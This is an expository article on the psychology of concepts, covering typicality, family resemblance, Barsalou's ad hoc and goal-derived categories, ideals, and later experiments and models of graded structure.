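# Goal-derived and ad hoc categories, and how human concepts depend on the task

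## Categories, typicality and correlated features

In the psychology of concepts, a category is a set of things that people treat as alike for some purpose. The members of many familiar categories, such as birds, chairs and vegetables, resemble one another in many ways at once. Other categories group things only because of something a person is trying to do. In *Ad hoc categories*, Barsalou (1983) gave the example of "things to take from one's home during a fire", whose members include children, a dog, a stereo and a blanket. These have little in common, and few people would see them as a group outside that situation.

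A category is a set of things in the world, and a concept is the mental representation a person uses to think about them. A poultry farmer and a birdwatcher may agree on exactly which animals are birds and still have rather different concepts of a bird. In the fire example, the dog and the photograph album were already in the house, and the emergency adds a concept that groups them together.

### Reading a category off the world

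Features of things tend to occur in clusters. An animal with feathers very probably has wings, and an animal with fur very probably does not. Rosch, Mervis and colleagues (1976), in *Basic Objects in Natural Categories*, called this the correlational structure of the environment. They were arguing against a view then common in psychology and anthropology, that children first perceive the world as a continuum and adults then teach them to divide it into separate, named things. They replied that this view would be reasonable only if every feature occurred equally often with every other, and that the actual world is nothing like that.

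The table below is a made-up illustration, though its first five features are among those that the students in their experiments listed for "bird".

| Animal | Feathers | Wings | Lays eggs | Flies | Chirps | Fur | Four legs | Save from the fire? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin in the garden | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | – | – | no |
| Pet canary | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | – | – | yes |
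| Hawk | yes | yes | yes | yes | – | – | – | no |
| Penguin | yes | yes | yes | – | – | – | – | no |
| Pet dog | – | – | – | – | – | yes | yes | yes |
| Fox | – | – | – | – | – | yes | yes | no |

Someone who had never heard the word "bird" could find the category in this table. Feathers go with wings and eggs and never with fur or four legs, so the rows fall into a block of four and a block of two. The canary and the robin have identical entries under all seven features, and so do the dog and the fox, yet the last column shows that the family carries out only one animal from each pair. No rule over these features could therefore pick out the things to save. A photograph album would have none of the features and would still qualify. An added column headed "belongs to the household" would mostly identify what to save, but the goal gives a person the reason to look at that column ahead of the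 other seven.

Common taxonomic categories, such as birds and furniture, are familiar categories that largely follow clusters of correlated features. A goal-derived category serves a goal and cuts across these clusters. It is also an ad hoc category if the goal is new and people have not yet established the category in memory.

### Measuring typicality

Some members of a category are better examples of it than others. Most people would say a robin is a better example of a bird than a penguin is. An item's typicality is how good an example of its category people judge it to be. The order of items by typicality, from the clearest cases to the doubtful ones, is the category's graded structure.

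The simplest way to measure typicality is to ask people how good an example each item is. In *Family Resemblances*, Rosch and Mervis (1975) had students rate items on a seven-point scale, where 1 meant a very good example of their idea or image of the category and 7 a very poor one. They told the students that a retriever is a very "doggy" dog and a Pekinese less so, and that how much they liked an item had nothing to do with how good an example it was. Another way is to have people rank a small set of items from best example to worst, as Barsalou did with sets of six.

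Experimenters can also measure typicality without asking people to rate it. They can time how quickly people confirm a statement such as "a robin is a bird", or ask people to name all the birds they can think of and note which come first and which come up most often. Rosch (1978) reviewed this work in *Principles of Categorization* and reported that these measures agree with the ratings, since people confirm typical members faster and tend to name them earlier. Ordinary speech reflects the same differences in typicality, as it is natural to say that a penguin is "technically" a bird but odd to say so of a robin.

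In *Natural categories*, McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978) asked thirty students to judge category membership for 540 pairs, such as apple and fruit, and repeated the test in a second session. The students agreed that a chair is furniture and that a cucumber is not. They disagreed with one another about items of middling typicality, such as bookends, and frequently changed their own answers about them between sessions. So the boundary of even a common taxonomic category shifts a little from one occasion to the next.

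### Family resemblance

To explain why a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin, Rosch and Mervis drew on the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who had argued that the things a word covers need not all have a feature in common. They may instead be linked like members of a family, where the first shares something with the second, and the second shares something else with the third. Rosch and Mervis proposed that an item is more typical the more features it shares with other members of its category and the fewer it shares with members of rival categories.

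Their score for the first part is easy to compute. Each feature gets a weight equal to the number of category members that have it, and an item's score is the sum of the weights of its features. Among the four birds in the table, feathers, wings and egg-laying each weigh 4, flying weighs 3 and chirping weighs 2:

- Robin (and canary): 4 + 4 + 4 + 3 + 2 = 17
- Hawk: 4 + 4 + 4 + 3 = 15
- Penguin: 4 + 4 + 4 = 12

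The score is closely related to average similarity, which is the average number of features an item shares with each of the other members. From here on, "family resemblance" means this average. Each weight includes the item itself once, so to get the average from the score, one subtracts the item's own number of features and divides by the number of other members. The robin's average is (17 − 5)/3 = 4, the hawk's is about 3.7 and the penguin's is 3. Adding "swims" to the penguin's features would raise its score by one but leave its average similarity unchanged, because no other bird in the table swims.

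That last point matters for the real data, since Rosch and Mervis found that typical and atypical items had roughly equal numbers of features. The features of atypical items were shared by fewer other members of the category.

### What the experiments of the 1970s found

In their first experiment, Rosch and Mervis used six categories (furniture, vehicles, fruit, weapons, vegetables and clothing) with twenty items in each. They asked 400 students to list the attributes of six items apiece, with a minute and a half for each item. They then compared the items' family resemblance with typicality ratings from earlier subjects. The rank correlations ranged from 0.84 for vegetables to 0.94 for weapons, which is very high for psychological data of this kind. Four of the categories had one attribute that all twenty items shared, and two had none. The shared attribute was often useless as a definition,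 as "you eat it" is for fruit. But the five most typical vehicles shared 36 attributes, while the five least typical shared two. Rosch and Mervis suggested that people feel sure a category has defining features, even when they cannot name any, because they are thinking of the best examples.

This correlation cannot show that shared features produce typicality, because people learned these categories long ago and under conditions nobody controlled. So Rosch and Mervis also built categories of six meaningless letter strings and controlled how many letters each string shared with the others. In one version, students learning to tell two categories apart made an average of 2.4 errors on the strings with the highest family resemblance and 9.5 on those with the lowest. After practice, they still classified the high-resemblance strings faster (532 milliseconds against 765) and ranked them as better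 examples. When every string overlapped equally with the rest, none of these differences appeared. The students had no use for the strings beyond sorting them, which suggests that the distribution of features is enough to produce a graded structure.

In a companion experiment, Rosch and Mervis taught the evenly overlapping strings alongside a second category that shared letters with some of them. The strings that shared the most letters with the second category became hard to learn and seemed like poor examples, even though their own category had not changed. So how typical something is depends partly on what people have to distinguish it from.

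The same object is a kitchen chair, a chair and a piece of furniture, and Rosch and colleagues (1976) asked whether one of these levels is privileged. They used cue validity, the probability that a thing belongs to a category given that it has a certain feature. In the table above, "lays eggs" has a cue validity of 1 for birds, and adding a trout would lower it to 4/5. The sum of cue validities over all of a category's features measures how distinct the category is. "Furniture" has a low sum because its members share so few features, and "kitchen chair" has a low sum because nearly everything true of it is also true of other chairs. The sum is highest at the level in between, "chair", which Rosch and colleagues called the basic level.

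Several kinds of evidence picked out the same level:

- **Shared attributes.** After judges had checked the students' lists, "furniture" had no attributes, categories such as chair, table and lamp had 7.0 on average, and narrower ones such as kitchen chair had 7.8.
- **Speed.** People confirmed that a picture matched a basic-level name in 535 milliseconds, against 591 for the broader name and 659 for the narrower one.
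- **Naming.** Asked simply to name pictures, students gave the basic-level name 1,595 times out of 1,618, though further tests showed that they mostly knew the others.

Together, these results are strong evidence that the everyday categories studied follow the clusters of features that people perceive. They are weaker evidence about categories in general, because Rosch and colleagues needed taxonomies in which each category sits inside a single larger one, and so excluded any broad category that cut across many others, such as food. That was sensible for their purpose, but goals tend to produce categories of this kind, so the experiments could not have shown how such categories behave.

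### Does the structure depend on who is looking?

In their 1976 study, Rosch and colleagues expected from anthropological work on folk botany that the basic level for living things would be that of oak, trout or sparrow, but for their students it was tree, fish and bird. They favoured the explanation that city-dwelling students did not know the features that separate a trout from a bass. In contrast, one subject who had been an airplane mechanic could list far more attributes of airplanes than the other students, went through different movements for the engines of different types, and pictured airplanes from underneath. Tanaka and Taylor (1991) later tested the effect of expertise systematically and found that, within their own field, experts name things by the narrower category as often as by the basic one and recognise them as quickly at either level.

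Rosch and colleagues concluded that categories form by a universal principle, but that their content varies because people live among different things and attend to different features of them. This variation is limited because people cannot invent correlations that are not there: "Humans can only ignore or exaggerate correlational structures."

By 1978 Rosch was less sure that features come before categories. Some of the attributes her subjects had listed, such as "seat" for a chair, seemed to mean little to anyone who did not already know what a chair was. A piano is "large" only compared with other furniture. "You eat on it", said of a table, presupposes knowledge of people and their habits. She still held that wings and feathers occur together, but now allowed that a perceiver's functional needs help determine which attributes they perceive. If that is right, a person's purposes can play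 a role before any clustering begins, when someone chooses which attributes to include.

### Objectives and abstractions

An objective is what a learner is rewarded, trained or selected for, whether the learner is a person, an evolving population or an artificial neural network. An abstraction is a representation that keeps some distinctions between things and drops others. (Rosch's "level of abstraction" refers only to how inclusive a category is.) The concept "bird" separates the canary from the dog but not from the robin, while "things to save" separates the canary from the robin but not from the dog. Which distinctions are worth keeping depends on the task, and neither concept represents the six animals more accurately than the other. Rosch and colleagues accepted this in their own theory, writing that an organism gains by not separating things when the difference is irrelevant to its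 purposes.

If categories mostly follow how features correlate in the world, then learners with different goals who encounter the same things should form similar abstractions, and differ mainly in how many of the correlations they have noticed. If categories mostly follow goals, these learners may keep drawing different distinctions however much they know. The studies of experts do not distinguish these possibilities, because an airplane mechanic both knows more about airplanes than a passenger does and has different goals.

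## Ad hoc categories

Categories that people make up on the spot help separate the effects of goals from those of knowledge. A family deciding what to save from a burning house, for example, has a new goal but has learned nothing new about its belongings. Barsalou ran a series of experiments comparing these ad hoc categories with familiar ones such as fruit and birds.

### A definition in two parts

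Barsalou defined ad hoc categories as sets that violate the correlational structure of the environment and that most people do not usually think of. Members of a set that violates this structure share few correlated features with one another and many with things outside the set. In the category of things to save from a fire, for example, a dog shares many of these features with a fox, which is outside the category. The category also meets the second condition, since people who have never faced a fire have no ready-made concept in memory of what to save.

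A category can meet either condition without the other:

| | Established in memory | Not established in memory |
|---|---|---|
| **Follows correlated features** | Birds, for an adult | Birds, for a very young child |
| **Cuts across correlated features** | Things to take camping, for a regular camper | Things to take camping, for a first-time camper |

The category of things to take camping is ad hoc only for a first-time camper. After a few trips it is familiar and no longer ad hoc, although it still cuts across clusters of features.

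The definition does not mention goals. Barsalou used them to explain why anyone would see such a mixed set as a category. Goals are needed because the definition also fits a random collection such as "blue, erase, riddle, monkey" (which he used as a comparison in one experiment). That collection violates correlational structure too, and people do not usually think of it.

### Barsalou's model

The model has two components, a process that compares things for similarity and a network of associations in memory. The comparison produces typicality. Each concept has a set of properties, and the concept of a category holds those that occur often among its members and rarely elsewhere. Following the psychologist Amos Tversky, Barsalou assumed that two concepts are more similar the more properties they share and the fewer they have separately. In simplified form:

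similarity = a × (shared properties) − b × (properties of the item alone) − c × (properties of the category concept alone)

The weights a, b and c set how much shared and separate properties count. Suppose that all three are 1, and that the concept of a bird consists of feathers, wings, egg-laying, flight and chirping. A robin has all five and scores 5, a hawk scores 4 − 1 = 3 and a penguin scores 3 − 2 = 1. A bat, with its wings, flight and fur, scores 2 − 1 − 3 = −2, and a dog, with fur and four legs, scores −7. The scores rank non-members too, so a dog is a clearer non-bird than a bat. Anything that scores close to the minimum for membership is a doubtful case.

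In the network, associations join concepts and properties, and they grow stronger with frequent and recent use. Common categories therefore have strong associations. The word "furniture" quickly brings chairs and tables to mind, and the words "oak", "maple" and "pine" bring "tree" to mind. The properties of a bird are also strongly linked to one another, which makes the concept easy to find in memory. People have had no chance to build these associations for a category they have never thought about.

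The comparison, by contrast, needs only two sets of properties, so it should work just as well on a new concept. The model therefore implies that members of ad hoc categories should vary in typicality as much as members of common ones. People should still find it harder to produce and remember the members of an ad hoc category, or to identify the category from its members. The rival possibility was that people treat an ad hoc category as a list whose members are all equally typical.

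### Typicality in a new category

In Experiment 1, twelve undergraduates worked through eight categories, including "ways to make friends", "times to write a term paper" and "ways to escape being killed by the Mafia". A short story introduced each one. In the Mafia story, a man called Roy has double-crossed the gang and knows he will be dead in a week if he stays in Las Vegas. The students then circled which of six options belonged to the category and ranked all six from the best example to the worst. Barsalou expected changing one's identity and moving to the mountains of South America to be a clear member, staying in Las Vegas to be a clear non-member, and moving to Reno to be a doubtful case.

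He scored agreement about membership from 0, for an even split, to 1, for a unanimous answer. Five of the eight items he had picked as doubtful averaged .17, while the other items in the same sets averaged .96. So ad hoc categories, like common categories, have uncertain boundaries in some places.

Agreement on the rankings averaged .87, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings. This overstates the evidence for typicality, because part of the agreement is only about what belongs in the category. Four of the sets had three members and three non-members. For these sets, students who put all the members first and then ordered each half at random would still agree at about .77. Barsalou also calculated agreement separately for clear members (.54) and clear non-members (.37), which is better evidence of typicality. The students saw some members as better examples than others,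 but agreed only moderately about their order.

In Experiment 2b, Barsalou compared nine ad hoc categories with nine common ones, using six examples from each. The examples ranged from popular answers in an earlier task to answers that only one person had given. Twelve students rated how typical each example was, and another twelve ranked the examples. The average agreement between one student and another was .56 for ad hoc categories and .50 for common ones in the ratings, and .54 for ad hoc categories and .57 for common ones in the rankings. Neither difference was statistically significant. The average ratings of the examples were spread at least as widely in the ad hoc categories (a standard deviation of 1.65, against 1.44 in the common ones), so the best and worst examples were about as far apart in both kinds of category.

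The students in Experiment 2b agreed about as well as people generally do about birds and furniture, even though their values were near .5 and earlier researchers had reported agreement of about .9 for common categories. Sôro (2019), in *Memory Illusions and the Malleability of Categorical Knowledge*, notes that the earlier researchers had compared the average ratings of two groups, and that such averages agree better the larger the groups are. If individuals' ratings correlate at .5, the averages of two groups of twelve will correlate at about .92.

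With nine categories of each kind, the study could have missed a modest difference. But agreement on the order of the members was far from zero, and it should have been close to zero if people treated ad hoc categories as plain lists.

### Producing and recalling the members

Experiment 2a used the same eighteen categories. Twenty students wrote down the first four examples of each that came to mind, which made 80 answers per category. These included an average of 20.33 different examples for common categories and 37.00 for ad hoc ones. For common categories, 84% of the students gave the most popular answer, compared with 56% for ad hoc categories. In a follow-up, twelve other students had 15 seconds per category and produced an average of 5.67 examples for common categories and 4.22 for ad hoc ones.

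Barsalou suggested that people find the members of a new category by generating candidates from familiar categories and testing each one. Someone who wants to watch the sunset from a restaurant might go through the local Indian and seafood restaurants and check each for large west-facing windows. This takes longer than following a ready-made association, and people who start from different familiar categories will arrive at different answers.

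The ad hoc categories may also simply have had more members, making any one answer less likely. Barsalou argued against this explanation on the grounds that common categories had a small set of favourites. On average, 1.21 examples per common category were named by at least sixteen of the twenty students. Fewer were named by eleven to fifteen students, and no example in any ad hoc category was named by as many as sixteen. If the students had merely been sampling from smaller sets, he argued, the number of examples should have kept falling as popularity rose. This is good evidence that familiarity matters, but it does not rule out an effect of category size, and he allowed that both might matter.

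Hambric, Jones and Kumar made a similar comparison in *Lexical Search Dynamics in Taxonomic, Thematic, and Ad hoc Categories* (2025), with 501 to 610 people per category. Participants had a minute to type as many examples as they could. They gave an estimated seven fewer for the ad hoc categories, "excuses for being late" and "things to rescue from a burning home", than for animals and occupations. Some of that gap may come from the typing, since "forgot to set my alarm" takes longer to enter than "dog". Still, the difference is in the same direction as Barsalou's, and the sample is far larger.

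In Experiment 3, which tested memory, Barsalou gave each of three groups of twelve students a list of 48 words in clusters of four. The first group's clusters came from common categories, and each followed the name of its category. The second group's clusters came from ad hoc categories and also followed their names, so "manufactured by humans" came before "telephone, helicopter, camera, refrigerator". The third group got unrelated words, such as "grease, spider, admiral, copper", with a row of Xs in place of each name. Barsalou matched the lists for how common the words were and how easily people could picture them. After a three-minute distraction, the students wrote down every word they could remember. The two groups with categories then tried again with the category names in front of them.

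| Average per student | Unrelated | Ad hoc | Common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the 48 words recalled | .33 | .42 | .58 |
| Clusters with at least one word recalled (of 12) | 7.33 | 7.33 | 9.42 |
| Words recalled from each of those clusters (of 4) | 2.15 | 2.72 | 2.94 |
| Words recalled that were not on the list | 1.08 | .92 | 2.42 |
| Share recalled with category names | – | .59 | .73 |

Students with ad hoc categories recalled words from exactly as many clusters as students whose clusters were meaningless, even though they had seen the category names only minutes before. Once they had recalled one word from a cluster, the category helped them recall others. Students with common categories recalled words from more clusters and more words from each, but they also "remembered" more words they had never seen. Strong associations explain both results, because "furniture" tends to bring a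 familiar piece of furniture to mind whether or not it was on the list. Within each type of category, Barsalou found almost no relation between the length of a name and how often students recalled words from its cluster, so the greater length of ad hoc names probably does not explain why they helped less.

### Finding the category from its members

In Experiment 4, the students instead saw four items and tried to name a category that included them all. Each of the 24 students worked through eight ad hoc sets, three common sets and three random sets, and half of the students first read a story about someone pursuing a goal. One ad hoc set was "move to the remote reaches of Wyoming", "sail around the world", "go to Mexico" and "become a drunk in Detroit", which are hard to connect without having read the story about Roy.

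The stories raised the students' ratings of how easy it was to find an ad hoc category from 4.29 to 6.33 on a seven-point scale, close to the 6.83 for common categories. Six judges then sorted the students' answers by meaning. In a set of twelve answers, they found nearly six different categories without a story but only slightly more than two with one. The stories made no reliable difference to how easily students identified fruit, birds and sports. If anything, they made these answers slightly more varied, because some students wrote "John's favorite fruit" instead of "fruit".

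Barsalou thought this was efficient. A chair also belongs to "emergency firewood" and "things that can prop a door open", and it would be distracting if every chair brought these categories to mind. The evidence for the effect of context has one weakness. A story about a man whom the Mafia wants to kill nearly states the category, so the students could probably have guessed it before they looked at the items. The experiment shows that people who know the goal can find the category, but not how much the items helped them.

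Abdel Rahman and Melinger (2011) found a related effect of context on speech. People have more trouble naming a series of pictures when all of them come from one category, a well-known form of interference. Objects linked only by a theme did not cause this interference until the researchers showed a title that stated the theme. Showing the title once before each block of pictures was enough. A theme is not a goal, but here too people's behaviour changed once they knew of a relation they would otherwise have missed.

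### Later studies of memory

Because people rarely notice an ad hoc category unless someone points it out, researchers can control when a person has the category in mind. Participants who read "penguin, giraffe, goat" will think of animals without being told, but few who read "bone, fly, car" will think of "things that dogs chase" until they see the label. Ishiguro, Guitard and Saint-Aubin (2025), in *Examining the semantic relatedness effect on working memory with ad hoc categories*, used lists from ad hoc categories to ask why people hold related words in mind more easily than unrelated ones. One explanation is that the category serves as a cue for retrieving the words. The labels slightly improved memory for the words over short intervals in two of the four experiments, and another experiment showed no improvement. They improved long-term memory substantially, so knowing the category seems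 to help mostly at longer delays.

Ad hoc categories can also produce false memories. In the standard procedure, people study a list of related words and then say which words they recognise in a test that includes a closely related word missing from the list. Psychologists had usually attributed false recognition of the missing word to existing associations, such as the one between "bed" and "sleep". In *Ad hoc categories and false memories*, Soro, Ferreira and colleagues (2017) used lists of things that share no consistent set of features and are related only by a goal, such as going for a picnic. Participants falsely recognised a considerable number of missing members, even when the lists had no label. The effect remained after the researchers controlled for existing associations between the words on a list and the missing one.

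This seems at odds with Experiment 3, in which students with ad hoc categories hardly ever recalled words that had not been on the list. The type of test may explain the difference. To recall a wrong word, people have to come up with it themselves, which requires associations that ad hoc categories lack. In a recognition test, they see the word and only have to judge whether it fits. Under the model, we would expect people to do better with ad hoc categories on the recognition task, because judging fit depends on similarity.

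It is less clear why people without a label made false recognitions, but they may have worked out the goal themselves. Sôro reports that in the first of the three experiments, participants who were better at identifying the themes made more false recognitions, but the second experiment did not confirm this correlation.

Sôro also studied ad hoc categories that lie wholly inside a common one, such as sports for someone with a bad back, where the new category has to compete with the established one. Participants falsely recognised words from the ad hoc category more often than words typical of the common category only when both the label and the listed words pointed to the ad hoc category. When either was missing, the familiar category cancelled or reversed this advantage. Forcing people to answer quickly did not change this pattern, which counts against the idea that they were deliberately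 rejecting typical sports as out of place.

### Hard cases and limits

"Things that can float" was one of the ad hoc categories in Experiments 2a and 2b. Membership depends on a condition that is both necessary and sufficient: a thing belongs if it can float and does not belong if it cannot. One might expect all the members to be equally good, and yet categories of this form had clear differences in typicality. Barsalou offered two explanations. Things can meet the condition to different degrees or with different frequency, as a sailboat is nearly always afloat and a basketball hardly ever is. People may also take account of properties that have nothing to do with membership. A doctor who fits the popular image of a doctor seems a better example than an equally qualified one who does not. Either way, the presence of typicality does not show that a category lacks a definition. (In 1983 Barsalou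 already suspected that properties relevant to the goal matter most for typicality in ad hoc categories.)

The goal this category serves is harder to identify. It would be useful to someone who has fallen off a boat, but the students who rated its members were given no story and had no use for it. Other categories fit the definition poorly for different reasons. "Nouns" appeared in Experiments 1 and 4, although undergraduates have known that category since school. "Is a liquid" appeared in Experiment 3, although liquids share a cluster of features, such as pouring, making things wet and taking the shape of their container. Barsalou chose his ad hoc categories by intuition and said he had not tested whether they violate correlational structure. Misplaced categories would make the two types look more alike than they are, so they could have contributed to the similarity in typicality, but they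 cannot explain the differences in memory.

The results of Hambric and colleagues partly fill this gap. Using a language model that represents the meaning of a word or phrase as a list of numbers, they found that successive answers were less similar in ad hoc categories than in taxonomic ones. The model rated "slept in" and "forgot to set alarm" as quite dissimilar, though both are natural excuses for being late. Hambric and colleagues regard this as a shortcoming, but it is closer to an advantage for testing Barsalou's assumption, because the question is whether the members resemble one another apart from the goal. A full test would also need to measure how much they resemble things outside the category.

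Barsalou's experiments each had at most 36 participants, all students, and he claimed only that some ad hoc categories have these properties. That is enough to refute the view that typicality requires clusters of correlated features, since one clear exception would suffice, but it does not show how typical his categories are of the ones people make in daily life.

The comparisons also cannot show by themselves whether fruit and birds are easier to remember than ad hoc categories because they follow correlated features or because they are familiar. Barsalou described unpublished work with Brian Ross that separated the two explanations. Other researchers had found that people who study a list of words can estimate quite accurately how many came from each common category, even when they do not expect the question. Barsalou and Ross found that people could not at first do this for ad hoc categories.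 After using the categories repeatedly for a week, people did as well with them as with common ones, although the members shared no more features than before. On this evidence, familiarity explains why common categories are easier to remember, and categories that cut across correlated features can gain the same advantage through use.

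## Ideals and typicality in goal-derived categories

In his 1983 experiments, Barsalou found that people rank the members of ad hoc categories about as consistently as they rank birds or furniture. Family resemblance does not readily explain this consistency. A child, a photograph album and a stereo are all things to save from a fire, but they hardly resemble one another, so resemblance gives little reason to rank one above another. Barsalou (1985), in *Ideals, Central Tendency, and Frequency of Instantiation as Determinants of Graded Structure in Categories*, investigated what determines typicality in goal-derived categories, both new and well established.

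Barsalou proposed that people compare each item with an ideal, a property value that would best serve the category's goal. For foods to eat on a diet, the ideal is zero calories. For clothes to wear in the snow, it is the greatest possible warmth, so a down jacket is a very good example.

### The middle and the edge of a category

The table below gives rough calorie counts for five foods that someone on a diet might choose. Their average is 50.

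| Food | Calories per 100 g | Distance from the average (50) | Distance from the ideal (0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celery | 15 | 35 | 15 |
| Melon | 35 | 15 | 35 |
| Apple | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Plain yoghurt | 60 | 10 | 60 |
| Boiled potato | 90 | 40 | 90 |

If typicality depended on closeness to the average, the apple would be the best example, and celery would be nearly as poor an example as the potato. If it depends on closeness to the ideal, celery comes first and the apple third. The average lies in the middle of the category, while the ideal of zero calories lies slightly beyond the edge furthest from the foods a dieter avoids, since all five foods contain some calories.

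People also arrive at the average and the ideal differently. To form an average they need some members, and the average shifts as they meet more. A lentil stew with 115 calories would raise the average to about 61, and yoghurt would replace the apple as the most central food. The ideal would stay at zero. A person can set the ideal before considering any food, by working out what losing weight requires. Ideals are therefore especially useful for new categories, which have no remembered members to average.

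Barsalou considered a third possible influence, frequency of instantiation, which is how often a person thinks an item occurs as a member of the category. This differs from how familiar the item is in general. Most people see chairs every day but have hardly ever seen one used as emergency firewood, so chairs are familiar but have a low frequency of instantiation in the category of emergency firewood.

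### Which influence predicts typicality?

In Experiment 1, Barsalou compared nine common taxonomic categories with nine goal-derived ones. Students rated how good an example each item was of its category. He measured family resemblance by having students judge how similar the items were to one another, and closeness to an ideal by having them rate the items on a property relevant to the category's goal. Students also estimated each item's frequency of instantiation and general familiarity.

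These measures overlap. People on diets often eat celery because it has few calories, so celery will score well on both ideals and frequency, and a simple correlation could credit one with the effect of the other. Barsalou therefore used partial correlations, which measure how closely two things vary together once the part that other measures can predict has been removed from both. Suppose that typicality correlates at .6 with ideals and at .6 with frequency, and that ideals and frequency correlate with each other at .5. The partial correlation between typicality and ideals, holding frequency constant, is then

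(.6 − .6 × .5) / √((1 − .6²)(1 − .5²)) ≈ .43

Some of the original .6 was due to frequency, but a good deal remains. Barsalou's own results, averaged over the categories of each type, were as follows:

| Partial correlation with typicality | Family resemblance | Ideals | Frequency of instantiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common taxonomic categories | .71 | .45 | .36 |
| Goal-derived categories | .05 | .44 | .51 |

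Squaring a measure's partial correlation with typicality gives the share of variation it accounts for, out of what the other measures leave unexplained. Family resemblance accounts for about half of this remaining variation in taxonomic categories and almost none in goal-derived ones. Ideals account for about a fifth in both. Frequency seems to matter somewhat more in goal-derived categories, but Barsalou concluded that ideals and frequency each predicted typicality about equally well in both types. General familiarity did not predict typicality in either type.

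The figure of .05 contradicts the simplest extension of Rosch and Mervis's theory, in which people would judge how typical each thing to save from a fire is by how much it has in common with the others. In Barsalou's 1983 model, typicality comes from comparing an item with the properties in the category's concept. That model is still consistent with the result if the concept of a goal-derived category contains the properties the goal requires, whether or not most members have them.

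The figure for ideals probably understates their influence. If dieters often eat celery because it is low in calories, and eating it often makes it seem a better example, then the ideal affects typicality partly through frequency. Holding frequency constant removes this indirect effect. People may also care about several ideals at once, as when a family wants to save things that are both precious and light enough to carry, and ratings of a single property would miss the others. But the influence could run the other way, because students may rate an item as better suited to the goal because they think it is a good example.

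### Changing the ideal

In his second experiment, Barsalou taught students new categories so that he could control both how close each member was to an ideal and how similar it was to the other members (its central tendency). The members were invented people. Some students were told the categories were physical education teachers and current events teachers, names that give an obvious reason to care how much someone exercises or follows the news. Others were told they were Q programmers and Z programmers, which give no such reason. Typicality depended on ideals when students learned the teacher names and on central tendency when they learned the programmer names.

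The experiment showed that both ideals and central tendency can cause differences in typicality, and that context can change which one does. The order of a category's members from best to worst is therefore not fixed. Someone who learned the five foods in the table as "foods in the fridge" would have no reason to put celery first, even though the foods and their calorie counts would be the same. Barsalou did not manipulate frequency of instantiation in this experiment, but he discussed other work suggesting that it also affects typicality.

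### Could similarity explain the results after all?

Barsalou's measure of family resemblance was rather rigid because it drew on overall similarity, which includes features irrelevant to the goal. Celery and cucumbers are both green, for example, but their color doesn't matter to a dieter. A defender of similarity could argue that people judge diet foods by their similarity to other diet foods in calories alone. If so, Barsalou would have found no effect of family resemblance simply because he measured the wrong kind of similarity.

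Voorspoels, Vanpaemel and Storms (2010), in *Ideal representations in a similarity space*, tested this possibility by comparing three mathematical models. They used similarity data to place items in a space of several dimensions, where similar items lie close together. Each model then predicted an item's typicality from its position.

- **Prototype model.** An item is more typical the closer it lies to the average position of all the members.
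- **Exemplar model.** An item is more typical the closer it lies to the individual members people remember. Each remembered member adds an amount that shrinks with distance: typicality = sum of exp(−distance).
- **Ideal-dimension model.** A line runs through the space in the direction of the ideal, and an item is more typical the further along it lies. If the item has coordinates x₁, x₂, … and the line has direction v₁, v₂, …, then typicality = (x₁v₁ + x₂v₂ + …) / √(v₁² + v₂² + …).

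The first two models can stretch or shrink each dimension of the space, which represents paying more or less attention to it. This answers the complaint about rigid similarity. The table of diet foods shows why attention may still not be enough. Suppose a person ignores everything except calories. The apple differs from the other four foods by 10, 15, 35 and 40 calories, and celery differs from the others by 20, 35, 45 and 75. However strongly the exemplar model weights calories, it will rate the apple above celery, because similarity to other members favours foods near the middle of the calorie range.

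For the taxonomic categories, Voorspoels and colleagues used existing data on eleven categories, such as fish, clothes and tools, each with 22 to 30 members. They collected new data for ten goal-derived categories, including wedding gifts, things to take to the beach and things to rescue from a burning house. They called all ten "ad hoc", though many people will already have an idea of what a wedding gift is. Eighty people produced examples, and thirty others rated how good the 20 to 25 examples chosen for each category were. Members of these categories can be hard to compare directly, as with tissues and candy, so the researchers did not ask for similarity ratings. Instead, sixty people sorted each category's members into piles on any principle they liked, and items that often ended up in the same pile counted as similar.

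A flexible model can fit almost any data if researchers choose its settings after seeing the data. To avoid rewarding flexibility, Voorspoels and colleagues averaged each model's fit over all its possible settings. They also repeated the analysis with different numbers of dimensions and drew conclusions mainly from categories where the result stayed the same.

| | Taxonomic | Goal-derived |
|---|---|---|
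| Categories tested | 11 | 10 |
| Categories with a consistent result | 9 | 9 |
| Exemplar model best | 8 | 2 |
| Ideal-dimension model best | 1 | 7 |

The prototype model was never convincingly the best of the three, though it came close for things used in baking an apple pie. In most of the goal-derived categories that favoured the ideal-dimension model, its predictions correlated with people's ratings at above .6 with its best settings. Two exceptions were things that help to win an election and ways of getting from Brussels to London, where it was the best of the three models but still did not predict the ratings well.

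Voorspoels, Storms and Vanpaemel extended this work in *Idealness and Similarity in Goal-Derived Categories* (2013), which compared the exemplar and ideal-dimension models in ten goal-derived categories. The ideal-dimension model was better at both fitting the ratings and predicting new ones in nearly all of the categories. They concluded that attention to a few relevant features is necessary but not sufficient to explain typicality in these categories, because extreme values of those features matter more than common ones.

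This is good evidence that typicality in goal-derived categories rises towards an edge, but weaker evidence that a goal determines which edge. The ideal-dimension model includes no information about dieting or fires, and its direction is chosen to best predict the ratings. The researchers did not try to interpret the dimensions, so the direction could reflect something other than the goal, such as how often people encounter an item in the category. Barsalou's experiments partly address this, because he measured a property relevant to the goal in one and changed how relevant a property seemed in the other.

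Ideals are also hard for theories of concept learning to explain. Folstein and Dieciuc (2019), in *The Cognitive Neuroscience of Stable and Flexible Semantic Typicality*, discuss a well-known type of neural network model that explains typicality by shared features. What the network learns about one bird also helps it process similar birds, so information about the most typical birds becomes the easiest to access. This advantage does not extend to an ideal such as zero calories, which few or no foods have. They suggest that these models could account for ideals only with additional input from a system outside the network that already represents the person's goal.

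Extreme items may seem typical of a goal-derived category partly because people learn it in contrast to another category. Goldstone, Steyvers and Rogosky (2003) had people learn categories of computer-generated faces. When people learned a category on its own, they tended to classify faces by closeness to its centre. When they learned it alongside a rival category, they were best at classifying caricatures, which exaggerate the difference between the two. Dieters also contrast two categories, foods to eat and foods to avoid. Contrast can explain why extreme items stand out, but the goal still has to determine which categories a person contrasts.

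### Good examples and typical ones

Kim and Murphy also questioned the evidence in *Ideals and Category Typicality* (2011). An ideal item often has unusual properties, which normally make it less typical. Ice cream with no calories would be ideal for a dieter, but it would be unusual ice cream. In their experiments, adults consistently regarded average items as representative of a category, even when the category served a goal. Kim and Murphy found no evidence that adults regard ideal items as representative.

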